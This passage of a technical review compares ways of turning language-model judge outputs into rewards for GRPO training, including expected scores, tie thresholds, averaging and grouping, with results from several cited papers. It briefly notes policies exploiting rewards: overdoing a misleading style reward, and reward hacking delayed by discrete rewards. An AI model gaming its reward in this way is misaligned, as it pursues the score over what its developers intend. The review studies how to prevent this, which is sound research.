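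Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that much of the error in reward models is of this consistent, learnable kind. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and scored several correct answers with Skywork, a scalar reward model. Novak Djokovic got −1.3, Barbora Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be 0.93, 0.86, −0.27 and −1.52. Training would strongly discourage the correct answer Cabal, perhaps because he is less famous. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because the scores themselves are far apart.

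Razin and colleagues found that policies learn slowly from rewards with low variance, but adding variance does not always help. Expected scores add variance between answers of different quality, which Viswanathan and colleagues describe as useful, but also between equally good answers, which they describe as harmful.

### Remedies

The simplest fix for inflated differences is to leave out the division. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only r_i − r̄. The third group in the table then produces advantages 30 times as large as the second's. The scale of the rewards also matters again, so a developer who changes the judge's range from 1–5 to 1–100 may have to adjust the training step size.

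Removing the division can also change what the policy learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With one such bonus, the division changed the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained policies with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted values. The paper uses advantages without the division for all its methods.

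Another option is to skip groups whose scores have a high average and low variance. *UniWorld-V2* (2025) does this for image editing, where the reward is a vision-language model's expected score on a scale from 0 to 5. For an easy instruction such as "change the car to red", nearly every edit succeeds, and the remaining differences in score are weak evidence of quality. The filter keeps groups of uniformly poor edits, so the policy can still learn from the least bad edit in each.

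*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) filters prompts before training. It keeps roughly the tenth of prompts with the most variation between answers, plus a few more to preserve hard cases. Training on a few hundred of these prompts gave better results than training on the full collection, which collapsed. The filter measures the model's certainty about individual tokens rather than a judge's scores, so this result only indirectly supports filtering by expected score.

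A tie threshold works within a group as well as between groups. If differences below 0.3 count as ties, the scores 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 become equal again. Viswanathan and colleagues show the limits of this approach with a simple model. True quality comes in whole steps, and the reward model's error is equally likely to be anything up to half a step in either direction. The model then always ranks a better answer above a worse one, but almost never gives equal answers the same score. With a threshold of ε steps, the two rates become

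$$\text{adjacent steps ranked correctly} = 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{equal answers tied} = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

At ε = ⅔, the model ranks 78% of adjacent pairs correctly and ties 89% of equal pairs, which gives the highest average of the two rates. Splitting the scale into bins at the midpoints between steps gets 100% on both.

This depends heavily on the assumptions, which guarantee that answers of different quality never overlap in score. With real rewards, nobody knows where to put the cutoffs between quality levels, and a badly placed cutoff turns 4.49 and 4.51 into 4 and 5. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the cutoffs by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. If an answer's score varies a lot between runs, small differences between it and nearby scores mean little, so the method groups those answers together. On the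 Ties subset of RewardBench 2, this made several popular reward models much less likely to separate equally good answers, but somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Developers can also average several judgements. Suppose the true differences within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between reward and quality is then 0.45 with one judgement and 0.71 with an average of four. But if the answers are truly equal, averaging doesn't help, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the smaller errors back up to full size. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the judgements share.

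### Expected Value Alignment

Instead of taking the judge's scores as given, as the methods so far do, developers can train the judge to make its expected score more accurate. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge this way in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* to score proof steps written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their 1.5-billion-parameter judge, Leibniz, writes a critique and then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for logic, fit with the current proof state, and clarity.

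The tokens "1" to "5" serve as anchors, and the reward is the expected score calculated from their probabilities. If the model gives 40% to a 3 and 60% to a 4, the reward is 3.6, although the text says 4. Experts had supplied fractional scores for the training data, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{E}[R_k]-R_k^{*}\big)^2,$$

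where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the text, K is the number of scores (three here), E[R_k] is the expected score, R*_k is the expert's score, and α is 0.5. The two terms pull in slightly different directions. For an expert score of 3.8, the training text contains a 4, so the first term favours certainty about 4, while the second favours an average of 3.8. The second term doesn't control the spread, either. A 20% chance of a 3 and an 80% chance of a 4 satisfy it, but so do a 30% chance of a 1 and a 70% chance of a 5.

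Ji and colleagues trained on about 1,800 examples and tested on 400. The last column of the table shows how often each model ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one for the same proof state.

| Model | Squared error, logic | Squared error, fit | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.842 | 1.154 | 0.612 | 72.4% |
| Small judge trained on text only | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
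| Scalar reward model | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Leibniz | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

Leibniz agrees with experts clearly better than the judge trained on text alone, whose score is the whole number it writes. But the two judges differ in both their training loss and how their scores are read. Calculating expected scores for the text-only judge would have shown how much the extra loss contributes. Leibniz's lead over the scalar reward model is less certain. Even if the 400 examples provided 400 independent pairs, the unpaired 95% interval for the 3.4-point difference in ranking would be about ±5 points. The scalar model also has the smaller squared error.

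The study supports the claim that expected scores agree better with people, who in this case were experts on proofs. Ji and colleagues argue that smoother rewards would also help reinforcement learning, but they leave training a policy to future work.

### Learning a score distribution from preferences

Fractional expert scores are expensive. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a judge's score distribution using only pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The judge gives probabilities to the scores 1 to 9, and the loss is −log of the probability that a random score drawn for the chosen response beats one drawn for the rejected response:

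$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(s)\sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t).$$

For the two goldfish poems scored earlier, poem A wins 54% of such draws, so the loss is 0.61 if annotators chose A. Ties count against the model, so the paper argues that training pushes the scores of chosen responses towards 9 and those of rejected ones towards 1. For a single pair, the push stops once the two score distributions no longer overlap. For example, the loss is already zero if the model gives the chosen response a 6 and the rejected one a 5, each with probability 1.

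Once trained, the ordinal probabilistic reward model uses the expected score as its reward. Using the most likely score instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because of ties, and the exact drop depends on the rule for counting them. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the choice of score mattered far more here than the choice of training loss.

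An optional step uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to steer responses towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. With this step, the error in the model's stated confidence about these three levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This error measures calibration against quality labels, not against the share of people who prefer one response.

The model's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.3%, but it did less well on real human votes. On the Chatbot Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, it scored 63.9%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for a Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. These models differ in their training data and base models, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. The paper's main experiments test how well the model scores and selects responses, so they provide evidence about agreement but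 not about policies trained with the model.

### Training a judge by comparing groups of scores

Song and colleagues also start from preference pairs, but their judge writes a critique before giving a score from 0 to 10. It assesses the chosen and rejected responses four times each. In the most successful version, each score for the chosen response gets a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the rejected response gets 1 if it is below the chosen response's average. GRPO then makes critiques that led to highly rewarded scores more likely.

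Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the rejected one gets 5, 6, 6 and 7. The rejected response's average is 6, so the chosen response's 6 gets a reward of −1. Its 7s and its 8 all get a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor an 8 over a 7.

A finer version of the reward used the logistic function of the score difference, which follows directly from the Bradley–Terry model, and it increased as the gap widened in the right direction. In this example, the 8 would get 0.86, each 7 would get 0.71 and the 6 would get 0.50. Training the judge with this reward collapsed. The judge kept widening the gap after it had the order right, and Song and colleagues think that GRPO's division amplified the effect until scores drifted to the extremes.

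The trained 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.2% across four benchmarks, up from 73.8% before training. Averaging eight judgements per response raised this to 81.4%. Fewer ties explain only part of that 4.2-point gain. The tie rate fell from 8.2% to 0.47%. Since ties get half credit, breaking those ties correctly 70% of the time would have added about 1.5 points. Most of the rest presumably came from averaging out differences between critiques, which isn't possible using the token probabilities after a single critique.

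In a test with a smaller judge, removing the critique lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The critique is therefore worth keeping, even though written reasoning makes a judge's token probabilities less informative.

### When a continuous reward clusters

Reading a probability instead of a whole number doesn't guarantee finely spaced rewards. Lian and colleagues compared four ways of getting a number out of a video reward model. One reads the score for the token "yes" when the model judges whether a video meets a criterion. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the probability of "yes" is the expected value of the verdict. Another adds a linear layer to the model's last internal state, and a third does the same at the position of a special token. The fourth, their own design, combines information from several layers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with "new generators" meaning videos from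 generators that did not supply training data.

| Reading of the score | Physics and deformity, new generators | Match with prompt, familiar generators | Match with prompt, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 78.66 | 72.41 | 31.92 |
| "Yes" token | 78.46 | 71.56 | 31.37 |
| Special token | 73.61 | 76.25 | 58.38 |
| Several layers | 80.08 | 79.02 | 60.25 |

For the match between video and prompt, the scores from the "yes" token and the linear layer took only a few distinct values, so many pairs had identical scores. As with LiFT earlier, accuracy far below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the models preferred the worse videos. Identical scores are still a defect when the scores are used as rewards in GRPO.

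The linear layer's scores clustered just as badly, so the "yes" token alone doesn't explain the clustering. The base model matters too. With Qwen2-VL, the "yes" token's scores did not cluster, and the method reached 55.28% on the same test, about a point below Lian and colleagues' design. With Qwen2.5-VL, the scores clustered and the result fell to 27.73%, compared with 59.06% for the best version of their design. A developer should therefore check the distribution of scores on new outputs before using any of these readings as a reward.

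In their second comparison of training with and without ties, Lian and colleagues used the probability of the "yes" token as the reward for physics and deformity, where its values had not clustered. With ties, the video generator's score for human realism improved about three quarters as much as it did with their own design. A probability can therefore work well as a reward if it varies enough. The realism score was automatic, and the experiment did not include a generator trained on plain yes-or-no verdicts.

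### Policies trained with finer and coarser rewards

*UniWorld-V2* reports gains from training image editors with a judge's expected score as the reward. On the ImgEdit benchmark, where GPT-4.1 rates the results, one editor improved from 3.71 to 4.02 and another from 4.35 to 4.48. Expected scores therefore seem good enough to train on, but these figures only compare editors before and after training, so we can't tell from them whether the judge's most likely score would have worked as well.

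Song and colleagues' policy experiment comes closer to testing whether expected scores lead to better policies. They used their judge to train Qwen2.5-7B, then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one judgement per answer and to 56.6% with the average of four. An average of sampled scores estimates the expected score, so this result supports the claim. However, the averages were compared with a single randomly sampled score, which is noisier than the most likely score, and exam accuracy doesn't measure what people like. Four judgements also take four times as much computation as one, although that was no more than the pairwise judges in the same comparison needed.

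Viswanathan and colleagues found an advantage in grouping scores into coarser rewards. In one experiment, they mixed a reward for following instructions with a misleading reward for style. Policies trained on the raw mixture overdid the style and followed instructions less well, while policies trained on the grouped scores kept following instructions. In a more realistic test with popular reward models, grouped scores were never significantly worse than raw scores on instruction following and mathematics, and were often much better. These rewards came from reward models rather than a judge's score distribution, but GRPO would treat small errors in either the same way.

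*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, made a comparison even closer to the choice between an expected value and a single verdict. A reward model estimated the probability that the policy's response was better than a reference answer. The continuous reward used that probability, and the discrete one used a coarser verdict. With a scalar reward model, the discrete reward gave better results and delayed reward hacking. The paper suggests that discrete rewards are closer to how people judge and harder to exploit. A simpler explanation may be that if a discrete reward only records whether a response beats the reference, a policy has nothing more to gain once all its responses do, whereas a probability can keep rising from 0.90 to 0.99.

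These results conflict less than they seem to, because averaging several judgements reduces random error, while grouping scores removes differences too small to trust. A developer can do both by averaging first and then treating nearly equal averages as ties. Grouping matters more as the policy improves and its answers become more alike. To find out which reward produces the policy people prefer, a developer would have to train a policy with each reward from the same starting point and have people compare the outputs.
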